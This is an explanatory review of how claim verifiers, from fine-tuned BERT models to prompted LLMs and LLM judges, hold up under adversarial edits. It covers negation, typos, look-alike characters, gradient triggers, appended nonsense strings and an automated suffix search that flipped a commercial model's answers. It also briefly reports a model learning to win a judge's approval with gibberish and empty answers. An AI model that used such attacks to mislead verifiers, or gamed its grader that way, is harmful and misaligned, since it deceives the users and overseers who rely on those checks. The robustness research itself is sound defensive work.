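# How robust large language model fact-checkers are to the attacks that defeated fine-tuned claim verifiers

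## How claim verifiers work, and what made the fine-tuned ones fail

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements are true. Its central component is the claim verifier, a model that takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or, in some datasets, conflicting evidence. Until about 2021, most verifiers were fine-tuned, meaning that researchers took small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa and trained them on many thousands of labelled claims. Large general-purpose models have since taken over much of the work. A prompted verifier is a large model that is instructed in plain words to judge a claim but has not been trained on the task. A retrieval-augmented verifier also searches for its own evidence before it answers.

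Fine-tuned verifiers did well on standard tests, but from 2019 on, researchers found that modest changes to a claim's wording could halve their scores. Whether larger models still have this weakness, or have different ones instead, depends a lot on which model researchers tested and when. Many of the published tests used open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their failures are poor evidence about the strongest models.

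### The FEVER dataset

Most of the early attacks targeted verifiers trained on FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification. A team of 50 annotators produced its 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, *FEVER*, 2018). An annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, wrote short factual claims from it, and then altered those claims in one of six ways: paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar or a dissimilar entity or relation, or making the claim more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence chose a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough evidence). For the first two verdicts, they also marked the sentences that justified their choice, which are called gold evidence.

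The verdicts are relative to Wikipedia, and the guidelines were cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. The right verdict is that there is not enough evidence. The claims are also simple. They average 9.4 words, counting punctuation marks as words, and only about 17% need evidence from more than one sentence.

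### One claim through three stages

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) includes the example claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". Wikipedia names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer, so the claim is refuted. A verifier has to find the right page, pick out the relevant sentence and conclude that it refutes the claim.

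*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) presents a BERT-based system for FEVER that shows how a fine-tuned verifier does this. The system collects candidate pages from a TF-IDF keyword search of Wikipedia, which gives rare words more weight, from Google results, and by matching page titles to the names and noun phrases in the claim. A small network on top of BERT then ranks the pages by title. BERT processes the claim together with each candidate sentence, and a second network picks five sentences, one at a time. With each pick, the second network also gives a provisional verdict based on all the evidence so far. If the first sentence it picked about *Bullitt* concerned the cast, the provisional verdict should be "not enough evidence", and it should change to "refuted" once the network picks the sentence naming Yates. The system averages these provisional verdicts to reach its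 final one.

A prompted verifier is a language model that follows written instructions instead of being fine-tuned to check claims. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) without changing their weights. Each prompt described the task, defined each verdict, gave the claim and the evidence, and asked for a verdict. One variant added two solved examples per verdict. Another ended by asking the model to think step by step, which makes it write out a chain of thought before its answer. Mamta and Cocarascu supplied the evidence, so the test involved no search.

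A language model with retrieval combines these stages. It typically turns the claim into search queries, reads the pages returned, selects the relevant passages and writes its answer. The system in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) works similarly. It handles text and images, searches the web and the social network X, and writes a short note correcting or explaining a post. The credits of *Bullitt* also probably appeared many times in a large model's training data, so the model could return the right verdict without using the evidence.

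### The four families of attack

An attacker can change the claim or tamper with the evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 published attacks on claims and 13 on evidence. The early attacks on claims fall into four families.

Negation is the simplest attack. Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules that match common sentence patterns in FEVER and rewrite them. The rules produced 29,495 new claims from 2,708 originals. One rule turns the example into "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which the same evidence now supports. They tested the rules on a network that is older and smaller than BERT and works by matching words in the claim to words in the evidence. Given the right evidence, its accuracy fell from 89% to 57% on simple negations. When the rule both negated and reworded the claim, accuracy fell from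 88.5% to 49%, about the same as guessing at random between supported and refuted.

Fine-tuned verifiers failed partly because of how annotators wrote FEVER's claims. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the verdict in a dataset without bearing on whether the evidence supports the claim, and negative phrases are a strong one. Only about a fifth of FEVER's training claims are refuted, but *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that the figure is 83% for claims containing "did not". Annotators who needed a false claim often just negated a true one, although the FEVER team had noticed the habit during trials and had the annotation software highlight the word "not" to discourage it. Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT model on the claims alone, with no evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, where always giving the same verdict would score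 33.3%. They then built a test set in which the claim's wording alone does not predict the verdict.

This shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. A verifier that took "not" as a sign of refutation would misjudge the *Bullitt* example, but it would correctly reject a true claim that negation had made false. Thorne and Vlachos suspected that verifiers also relied on word overlap, since a negated claim still shares nearly all its words with the evidence and so looks supported. Their accuracy figures do not separate the effects of the two shortcuts.

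Rewording a claim doesn't change its meaning, so "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" is still refuted. The same word-matching network lost less here, falling from 89% to 77% with gold evidence. Other systems did worse. When it had to find its own evidence, Athene, one of the best entries in the first FEVER competition, fell from 69% to 40% on the reworded claims. Thorne and Vlachos found that it labeled most of them "supported".

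A multi-hop claim requires the verifier to combine two or more pieces of evidence. Hidey and colleagues took the claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy and added that its director was "a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". The verifier then has to find on one page that Shane Black directed the film and check his nationality and credits on another. On average, systems at the time failed on 88% of supported multi-hop claims and 93% of refuted ones, counting a right verdict with the wrong evidence as a failure. Many of the failures occurred in the search for evidence. An earlier system from the same group had found all the necessary evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more.

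A trigger is a short string that pushes the verifier towards a chosen verdict when an attacker adds it to many different claims. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for single-word triggers against a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. They started with a neutral word and used the model's own gradients to estimate which replacement would push it furthest towards the wrong verdict. In symbols, they looked for the word *w* that minimises

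(e_w − e_t) · ∇L

where e_w and e_t are the vectors that stand for the candidate word and the current trigger inside the model, and ∇L is the gradient, averaged over many claims, of the model's loss for the verdict the attacker wants. Putting one of the ten best words in front of supported claims cut the model's F1 score on them (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 0.938 to an average of 0.060.

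That drop overstates the model's weakness, because many of the best triggers were words like "nobody", "neither" and "nowhere". Adding "nobody" to the front of a true claim may well make it false, in which case "refuted" is the right answer. When Atanasova and colleagues made the search also favour words that preserved the claim's meaning, F1 still fell, but only to 0.702. The search also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models.

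In a 2019 competition, some teams built verifiers and others wrote claims to break them. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that every system scored lower on these adversarial claims than on ordinary FEVER claims. The system that did best on ordinary claims, which was built on BERT, scored 68.46% on them and 35.82% on the adversarial ones. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because few people would still choose such models to verify claims.

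### What an attack result measures

The trigger result shows why it matters whether a change alters the correct verdict. A label-preserving perturbation is a controlled change that leaves the correct verdict the same, like the rewording of the *Bullitt* claim. A label-flipping perturbation, like the negation of that claim, reverses the correct verdict. A verifier that fails label-preserving tests is reacting to something it should ignore, while one that fails label-flipping tests is missing a change that matters. Both kinds of test are needed because a verifier that never changed its verdict would pass every label-preserving test and fail every label-flipping one.

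Both kinds of attack depend on the altered claims being labelled with the correct verdicts. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues checked samples by hand. An automatic paraphrasing method produced the highest error rate of any attack they tried, 65.6%, but only 34% of its claims were sound, meaning grammatical and correctly labelled. The hand-written rules produced an error rate of 63.2%, and 89.5% of their claims were sound. The researchers therefore scored each attack by multiplying its error rate by its share of sound claims. The paraphrasing attack had the lowest score, below a sample of unaltered FEVER claims.

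The usual measure of an attack's strength is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (claims judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it) ÷ (claims judged correctly before the change)

Suppose a verifier judges 80 of 100 claims correctly. After a label-preserving change, it gets 16 of those 80 wrong but happens to get 6 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, while the attack success rate is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%. The 10-point fall in accuracy differs from the attack success rate because the latter counts only the claims the verifier first judged correctly and doesn't subtract the 6 newly correct judgments from the 16 new errors.

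Published attack success rates do not always follow the definition. In Mamta and Cocarascu's test, typing errors lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 94.01% to 75.03%, and they report an attack success rate of 20.18%. That is the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy, and most of their other figures for BERT match the same calculation. In the worked example, it would give 12.5% instead of 20%. The result can never exceed the true rate, so such figures are best taken as minimums.

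The choice of measure can also change which model looks more robust. The same typing errors lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, prompted without examples, from 57.43% to 44.22%. BERT's accuracy fell by more percentage points (19 against 13), but Llama's fell by a larger share of its original value (23% against 20%).

Whether the verifier received gold evidence matters just as much. A test with gold evidence measures only the last stage, reaching a verdict from the right sentences, while a test of the whole pipeline measures what a user would get. With gold evidence, the best version of the original FEVER baseline was right 88% of the time. The full pipeline, which also had to return correct evidence, scored 31.87%.

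A higher score on the gold-evidence test doesn't necessarily mean a better system, either. Thorne and colleagues trained two versions of that baseline, which differed only in the sentences used as evidence for claims labeled "not enough evidence". The version trained on random Wikipedia sentences scored 88% on the gold-evidence test, and the version trained on sentences from a closely related page scored 81%. In the full pipeline, however, the first scored 24% and the second 33%. Random sentences are easy to dismiss as off topic, whereas a real search tends to return sentences that are on topic but don't settle the claim.

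Attacks further complicate the comparison between gold-evidence and full-pipeline tests. Thorne and Vlachos's rules lowered their word-matching network's accuracy by 20 points with gold evidence but by only 11 points in a full pipeline with a weak search stage. The pipeline was no more robust, since it started at 50.5% accuracy instead of 87.9% and the relative loss was about 22% in both settings. An attack can also damage the search itself, which a gold-evidence test cannot detect. The competition system Papelo used a trained model to choose evidence sentences, and the share of the necessary evidence it found fell from 69% to 48% on the altered claims. Plain keyword search's share fell only from 39% to 35%.

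### Language models already do this work

People now ask language models to check claims on a very large scale. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok, the chatbot built into X, and to the AI search engine Perplexity between February and September 2025. It also reports that, on 188 posts, Grok-3's verdicts matched those of a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers matched each other (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) reports slightly lower agreement between Grok and professionals, at about 54%.

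Language models also write for Community Notes, the programme in which X's users add corrections to posts. A note appears once raters with differing views agree that it helps. Over three months, the system in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* wrote 1,614 notes, and raters across the political range judged them more favourably than human notes on the same posts. This is good evidence that people find such notes useful, but it is little evidence of resistance to attack, since the trial was not designed to test posts worded to mislead the note writer.

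The share of Community Notes written by AI has grown quickly. Eight AI bots now write half of them, according to an Indicator report linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

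## Misspellings, rewordings and appended phrases

Social media posts often contain typos, slang and odd characters, which some people add on purpose to get past automated filters. A robust verifier would give the same verdict on a claim with or without them. The most detailed test of this for prompted verifiers is FACTEVAL, a benchmark by Mamta and Cocarascu that applies 17 kinds of edit to FEVER claims (16 if contractions and expansions count as one).

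### The FACTEVAL test

Word-level edits turn "did not" into "didn't" or the reverse, write numbers as words, replace adjectives with synonyms, shuffle the word order, break subject-verb agreement, repeat a word, or copy the first quarter of the claim onto its end. Other edits introduce typos or misspell words the way they sound, using a dictionary of real misspellings. Character-level edits swap, repeat, insert or delete letters, substitute look-alikes (such as "ñ" for "n"), or replace letters with digits, so that "Mexican" becomes "M3xican". Another edit appends an empty statement to the claim.

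The test set has 9,999 claims, divided equally among the three verdicts, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the claims are edited, not the evidence. The edits fall on random words, so the test measures resistance to noise more than resistance to an attacker, who would choose the words that matter most.

Mamta and Cocarascu compared a BERT model fine-tuned on FEVER with three prompted models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B was the base version, which had not, and this may explain some of its poor results. The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered claims and the percentage of that accuracy lost after each of four kinds of edit. The last two columns use the heavier of two settings, which alters about half the text.

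| Verifier | Accuracy, unaltered claims | Loss: synonyms | Loss: typos | Loss: look-alike characters | Loss: digits for letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.0% | 13% | 20% | 25% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 57.4% | 18% | 23% | 17% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 66.6% | 5% | 11% | 23% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 72.7% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, with examples | 83.8% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 49% |
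| Mistral 7B, chain of thought | 81.1% | 7% | 9% | 20% | 47% |
| Gemma 7B, no examples | 77.4% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| Gemma 7B, chain of thought | 72.1% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 39% |

These losses come from the published accuracies. Gemma with solved examples is missing because its figures are inconsistent. Nine of its attack success rates imply a starting accuracy of about 53%, not the listed 61%, and its results for typos and synonyms are identical. In another set of results from the same test, Gemma does much better with examples than without them, the reverse of the main results. The two columns may be swapped, so Gemma's row without examples may also be unreliable.

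Before any attack, BERT is 10 points more accurate than Mistral prompted with examples, but synonyms bring both down to about 81%. Mistral leads by 78% to 75% after typos and by 78% to 64% after heavy phonetic misspelling. When the word order is shuffled, however, BERT leads by 73% to 60%.

Replacing letters with digits badly hurt every model's performance. The percentage drops look smaller for the weaker models partly because those models started closer to the level of guessing. The heavy version of this edit removed about 75% of BERT's advantage over guessing, 81% of Mistral's with examples, and 83% of Llama's without examples.

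### A loss common to unrelated edits

A prompted Mistral appears less accurate than BERT but more robust, although BERT's losses are strangely similar across different rewordings. BERT scored 81.4% after contractions, 81.8% after expansions, 81.6% after numbers became words and 81.4% after synonyms, each about 12 points below its score on the original claims.

Many FEVER claims contain no contraction, number or adjective, so each of these edits should leave much of the test set unchanged. A fine-tuned BERT returns the same verdict when its input is the same. Expanding contractions could therefore lower its score by 12 points only if changes such as "didn't" to "did not" turned at least 12 of every 100 verdicts from right to wrong. It is hard to believe that four unrelated edits would each lower the score by almost the same large amount.

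A more likely explanation is that the altered test sets share some other difference from the original one, though this is only an inference from the published numbers. The prompted models show the same pattern. Across the sets with contractions, expansions and numbers written as words, Llama prompted without examples scored between 47.2% and 47.6%, and Mistral prompted with chain of thought scored between 75.9% and 76.3%.

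The hidden difference could be the evidence used for claims labelled "not enough evidence". FEVER has no gold evidence for these claims, so researchers have to supply some, and a different choice for the altered sets would shift a third of the results. Formatting is another possibility, since some of the published altered claims also lost their capital letters. Or each altered set may contain only the claims that the edit changed, but then claims with contractions and claims with numbers would have to be equally hard, which would itself be a coincidence.

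Retraining results give some further support for a common cause. When Mamta and Cocarascu trained BERT on both altered and clean claims, it still scored at most 79% on every altered set they tried, but kept at least 93% on the original claims. They released their data, so counting the claims that each edit changed should help determine whether there is a common cause.

If there is a common loss, a fairer baseline is each model's average score after contractions, expansions and numbers written as words. That average is 81.6% for BERT and 81.9% for Mistral with examples, so the two baselines are nearly equal. The table below gives the further loss from each edit.

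| Edit | BERT, further loss | Mistral 7B with examples, further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Typos | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Phonetic misspelling, heavy | 17.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Look-alike characters, heavy | 10.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Digits for letters, heavy | 32.9 points | 38.9 points |

On this reading, Mistral handles common misspellings better but has no advantage on altered characters. BERT's apparent weakness on synonyms almost disappears.

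Some of the remaining errors are also not really the verifier's mistakes, because the edit changed the claim's meaning but not its label. One synonym edit turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard", and a verifier could reasonably answer that there is not enough evidence about a film of that name. A letter swap in another claim changed a release year from 1997 to 1979, which made the true claim false, but its label stayed "supported".

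### Why altered characters do so much damage

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the model looks up a vector for each one. A common word like "Mexican" is often a single token, and its vector has gained many associations through training. "M3xican" is not on the list, so the tokenizer has to build it from fragments, perhaps "M", "3", "x" and "ican". The model then has to connect those fragments to a nationality and match them to "Mexican" in the evidence.

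A human reader may not notice a look-alike character, but it has a different code, so the word again breaks into unusual pieces. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models that grade text, describes a related weakness. Separator characters inserted into a word split it into units with distorted vectors, and the model becomes worse at recognising harmful content.

This helps explain why phonetic misspellings reduced Mistral's performance so little. Its training text probably included a lot of informal writing, with many common misspellings in context. It probably included far fewer sentences in which half the letters are digits or foreign look-alikes. FACTEVAL did not test larger models, which have more capacity to learn such spellings.

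When a model can't recognise a name, it can't connect the claim to the evidence. Several published failures fit this explanation. When claims contained look-alike characters, the models often changed their verdict from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough evidence". That mistake is less harmful than reversing the verdict, but it would still let a false claim through uncorrected.

Chain of thought made Mistral more accurate but did not make the models more stable. Mistral's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.1% on unaltered claims, and most of that gain remained on claims with typos (73.5% with chain of thought, 67.0% without). But the accuracy lost to alterations also grew, from 3 to 6 points for synonyms and from 26 to 38 points for heavy use of digits. Part of this increase comes from the loss common to all the altered sets, which doubled from about 2.4 to 5 points. The rest plausibly arises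 because the model reasons from tokens it has already misread. More steps help only if one of them restores the intended word, which a 7-billion-parameter model may seldom do.

Giving models examples of altered claims helped against some attacks but not others. Training BERT on altered claims raised its accuracy on heavy digit substitution from 48.7% to 77.1% but did not improve its accuracy on swapped letters. Mamta and Cocarascu also put six altered claims into Mistral's prompt. Its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 51.1% on heavy digit substitution but fell from 78.5% to 74.3% on claims with inserted letters, perhaps because the noisy examples made the prompt harder to follow.

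### Edits that hide earlier fact-checks

In all of these tests, the verifier received its evidence. In practice, edits to a claim can also interfere with the search for evidence. Fact-checkers often look first for an existing fact-check of the same claim, a task called claim matching. Most systems do this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.

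*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa et al., 2025) tested how well such models find the right fact-check after someone edits a claim. GPT-4o wrote the edited claims and then, using a second prompt, removed any that the fact-check no longer applied to. In a human evaluation, every edit this filter accepted was valid, but the filter also rejected almost half of the valid edits, so the final test may over-represent milder ones.

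The results depended heavily on the model. The researchers measured mean average precision, which is high when the relevant fact-checks appear near the top of the search results. On a set of tweets, putting the whole claim in capitals lowered the score of one small model, all-distilroberta-v1, by 35.4 points. The scores of two others, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, did not drop, probably because these models first convert all text to lower case. Typos lowered the score of plain keyword search by about 15 points, since a misspelled keyword no longer matches anything.

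Negating a claim can change its verdict, but a good search should still return the same fact-check. A fact-check of "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" is just as useful to someone who has read the opposite. Yet a single negation lowered sentence-t5-large's score by 27.2 points.

Embedding models built from large language models did much better. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, based on Mistral 7B, lost at most 2.9 points on any of the 14 edits to the tweets, including typos, capitals and four English dialects or English-based creoles. Finding a similar text is easier than judging whether it supports a claim, so this result is compatible with Mistral's losses in FACTEVAL. It suggests that a search stage built on a larger model can handle most ordinary edits, though it needs more computing power.

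Many systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that re-sorts the first search's results. Magomere and colleagues found that a strong reranker recovered only part of the loss, because it can't promote a fact-check that the first search didn't return. Measures applied during training or search to make the weaker embedding models more robust gained up to 17 points on familiar data and 10 on new data.

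Informal wording can also make evidence harder to find. In a 2021 experiment described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, one Wikipedia search tool found 90% of the relevant documents for the original FEVER claims, but only 72.2% after the claims were rephrased in a conversational style. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports that attacks using a language model to rephrase claims persuasively worsened both the search for evidence and the verdicts.

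### How consistent the strongest models are

FACTEVAL tested only small models. There is more recent evidence, from outside fact-checking, on whether the best models of late 2026 answer consistently when a question changes slightly.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

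Much of that drop may have causes other than wording. Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers the score. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row will all be right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also selected for difficulty, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four attempts. Finally, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which is not needed to judge a written claim.

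The exam suggests that the strongest models are fairly stable when text is reworded in ordinary ways, and probably much more stable than the 7-billion-parameter models in FACTEVAL. But the variants were natural questions, not attempts to mislead, and the exam doesn't show how the same models would handle a claim full of look-alike characters.

### Appended phrases

Since the 2020 gradient-based search for triggers against RoBERTa, researchers have run similar searches on large open models, mostly to find strings that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these strings transfer inconsistently to other models, and least well to models trained on human preferences between answers. An attacker therefore can't rely on a trigger found on an open model to work on a commercial one.

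FACTEVAL includes a cruder version of the attack, which appends the same short tautology three times to every claim. The tautology doesn't change the claim's meaning, and nobody optimised it against any model. Mistral with examples fell from 83.8% to 77.5%, and BERT ended at 80.3%, barely below its score after contractions. But Llama with examples fell from 66.6% to 41.2%, a larger loss than without examples. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the added text disrupts the pattern Llama infers from the solved examples. This is plausible for a base model, which continues the text it is given and has not been trained to follow instructions.

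Studies of language models as judges, meaning models that grade another model's answers, give a better idea of how larger models respond to meaningless text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response to grade. The response was always one of ten strings with no real content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening that announced a solution without giving one, so the right grade was always "no".

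Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B approved these non-answers 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time. The commercial models did better, at 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Rates varied widely between question sets. Claude approved almost none of the empty responses to general factual and commonsense questions, but on one set of maths problems it approved a blank response 57.7% of the time.

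Larger models were not reliably more robust. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters gave few false approvals and judged responses well, while the 32- and 72-billion versions gave false approvals far more often. One possible reason is that a larger model solves the problem itself and then compares that solution with the correct answer, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion model's false approval rate on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation.

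Chain of thought was no more dependable here than in FACTEVAL. Combining it with a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false approval rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled as wrong, to a training set of 160,000. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the enlarged set approved empty responses 0.1% of the time and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar effect when a judge rewards a model during training on maths problems. With an ordinary judge, the model learned to win approval with gibberish and eventually with empty answers. A hardened judge cut the average number of false approvals from 655 to 42.

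These results apply only partly to fact-checking. Like a fact-checker, the judge compares a statement with a trusted text, but the empty strings replaced the answer instead of being added to one. Someone trying to mislead a fact-checker has to include an actual claim, which the verifier can compare with the evidence.

A closer parallel is *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026), which attacked Jev, a commercial language model that picks from a list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The developer's question and the document to be judged go into separate fields, and the attacker could add text only to the document. Common injection phrases, which tell a model to ignore its instructions or to give a particular answer, changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests.

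Phrases found by an automated search did much more damage. The search used only the probabilities that Jev returned, and the researchers barred any word that named the subject of the question so that the correct answer would stay the same. For each of ten document datasets, the search developed one short suffix on ten examples. On documents that the search had not used, these suffixes reversed an average of 43% of answers, ranging from 10% on news texts to 67% on patents, while a neutral note reversed none. On two further datasets, which recorded the actions of AI agents, the suffixes reversed 3% and 30% of answers. One suffix developed on scientific papers reversed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets with different questions.

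This means that a verifier can score well against a fixed list of phrases, or against random edits like FACTEVAL's, and still be seriously vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Closed models also lose some of the protection they seemed to have when triggers required gradients. But Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds with no written reasoning, and most of the questions were about a document's topic, not whether evidence supported a claim. A verifier that returned only a verdict, without probabilities, would also give the search much less information to guide it.

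## Negation and antonyms

Unlike most of FACTEVAL's edits, negating a claim reverses the correct verdict. Fine-tuned verifiers struggled with this partly because "not" was associated with refuted claims in FEVER, and many models of that period had also seen few negations in training. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) cites counts in which 23% to 30% of sentences in general English text contain a negation, compared with about 9% in some datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also cites findings that BERT, RoBERTa and other older models often gave identical outputs for opposite statements.

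A prompted verifier is not trained on FEVER's labels, so it should be less likely to treat "not" as a sign that a claim is false. But it still has to detect the word, identify what it applies to and reverse its verdict.

### What consistency requires

Let V(p, E) be the verdict on a claim p given evidence E, and let ¬p be the claim's negation. A verifier is consistent under negation if

V(¬p, E) = ¬V(p, E)

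Negating a claim should swap the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" but leave "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" unchanged, because evidence that does not settle a claim does not settle its negation either. For models that give probabilities, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes the same requirement as P(p) = 1 − P(¬p), where p is a claim and ¬p is its negation.

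Suppose the evidence is "Doctors found the drug safe in adults. They have not tested it in children." The table gives the correct verdict on four claims about each group.

| Claim | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | supported | not enough evidence |
| The drug is not safe (negation) | refuted | not enough evidence |
| The drug is unsafe (antonym) | refuted | not enough evidence |
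| The drug is not unsafe (double negation) | supported | not enough evidence |

For adults, a verifier that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would get the double negation wrong, and one that relied on word overlap would probably get the simple negation wrong.

Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always reverse the verdict on a claim. If the evidence is that a drug had no effect on blood pressure, it refutes both "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure". Logicians call such claims contraries, which can both be false, whereas exactly one of two contradictories must be true. Researchers who build a test by swapping in antonyms therefore have to check that each pair of claims is contradictory.

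The position of the negation also matters, because adding "not" to a refuted claim reverses the label only if it negates every part that is wrong. "Bullitt was directed by Phillip D'Antoni and released in 1968" is refuted because the director is wrong. Negating the first half makes the claim true, but negating the second half leaves it false. *FactKG* (2023), a dataset of claims about facts in a database, uses this rule to assign its labels.

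A consistent verifier can still be wrong, since one that gets both p and ¬p backwards satisfies the formula. Logic also can't catch every misleading claim. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that a claim can follow validly from true premises and still lead readers to a false conclusion, because people routinely infer more than a sentence strictly implies.

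### Consistency on facts from knowledge graphs

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) tested this property directly. The researchers asked models whether statements built from facts in knowledge graphs were true. Knowledge graphs are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers negated a fact by swapping its object for another. In the *Bullitt* example, "directed by Peter Yates" might become "directed by Phillip D'Antoni".

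They also tested combined claims. With V now returning only true or false, a consistent verifier satisfies

V(p and q) = V(p) and V(q)

V(p or q) = V(p) or V(q)

These rules need care when "not enough evidence" is a possible verdict. For example, "The drug is safe for children or it is not" is true even when there is not enough evidence to support or refute either half.

Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, was consistent on only 3% of pairs when it received no supporting facts, so it must have given the same answer to nearly every statement and its negation. Random answers would be consistent about half the time. When the prompt included facts from the graph, Llama 2's consistency rose to 77%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 91%, and an added instruction raised this to 98%. Models were less consistent on the more complex combinations.

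The improvement with supporting facts is encouraging for verifiers that receive evidence, although at 77%, almost a quarter of the pairs are still inconsistent. Swapping an object mainly tests whether a model can tell a true fact from a false one. It doesn't test whether the model understands "not", since the word need not appear. The swapped claim may also be a contrary rather than a strict negation. GPT-4o's high score is therefore better evidence that it can compare a claim with a list of facts than that it can handle negated sentences.

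### Judging negated text

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, studied the effect of negation on hallucination detection, in which a model decides whether a text contains something false or unsupported. This task is close to claim verification, since the model often receives a source text to check against.

GPT-4o added a single "not" to each text to reverse its correct label. Three more runs of GPT-4o then checked the texts, and the researchers kept only those that passed every check. They inspected all 1,950 remaining pairs by hand and fixed a few errors.

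The table shows results on the largest part of the dataset, which covers question answering, dialogue and summaries. Each prompt included two solved examples. The last two columns show how many of the 600 hallucinated and 600 faithful texts each model classified correctly after negation.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, negated | Hallucinated texts recognised | Faithful texts recognised |
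|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 49% | 504 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 51% | 422 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63% | 51% | 578 | 39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 42% | 467 | 37 |

Mistral classified almost everything containing "not" as a hallucination. FEVER's wording encouraged the same error in fine-tuned verifiers, but Mistral had not been trained on FEVER's labels.

Some of these judgments may be reasonable, however. Suppose the question is who directed *Bullitt*, and the false answer "Phillip D'Antoni directed it" is changed to "Phillip D'Antoni did not direct it". The new answer is true, but a model might mark it down because it doesn't answer the question. Negated summaries have a similar problem, because a summary seldom lists things that did not happen. The problem would arise less often in claim verification, since a claim doesn't have to answer a question.

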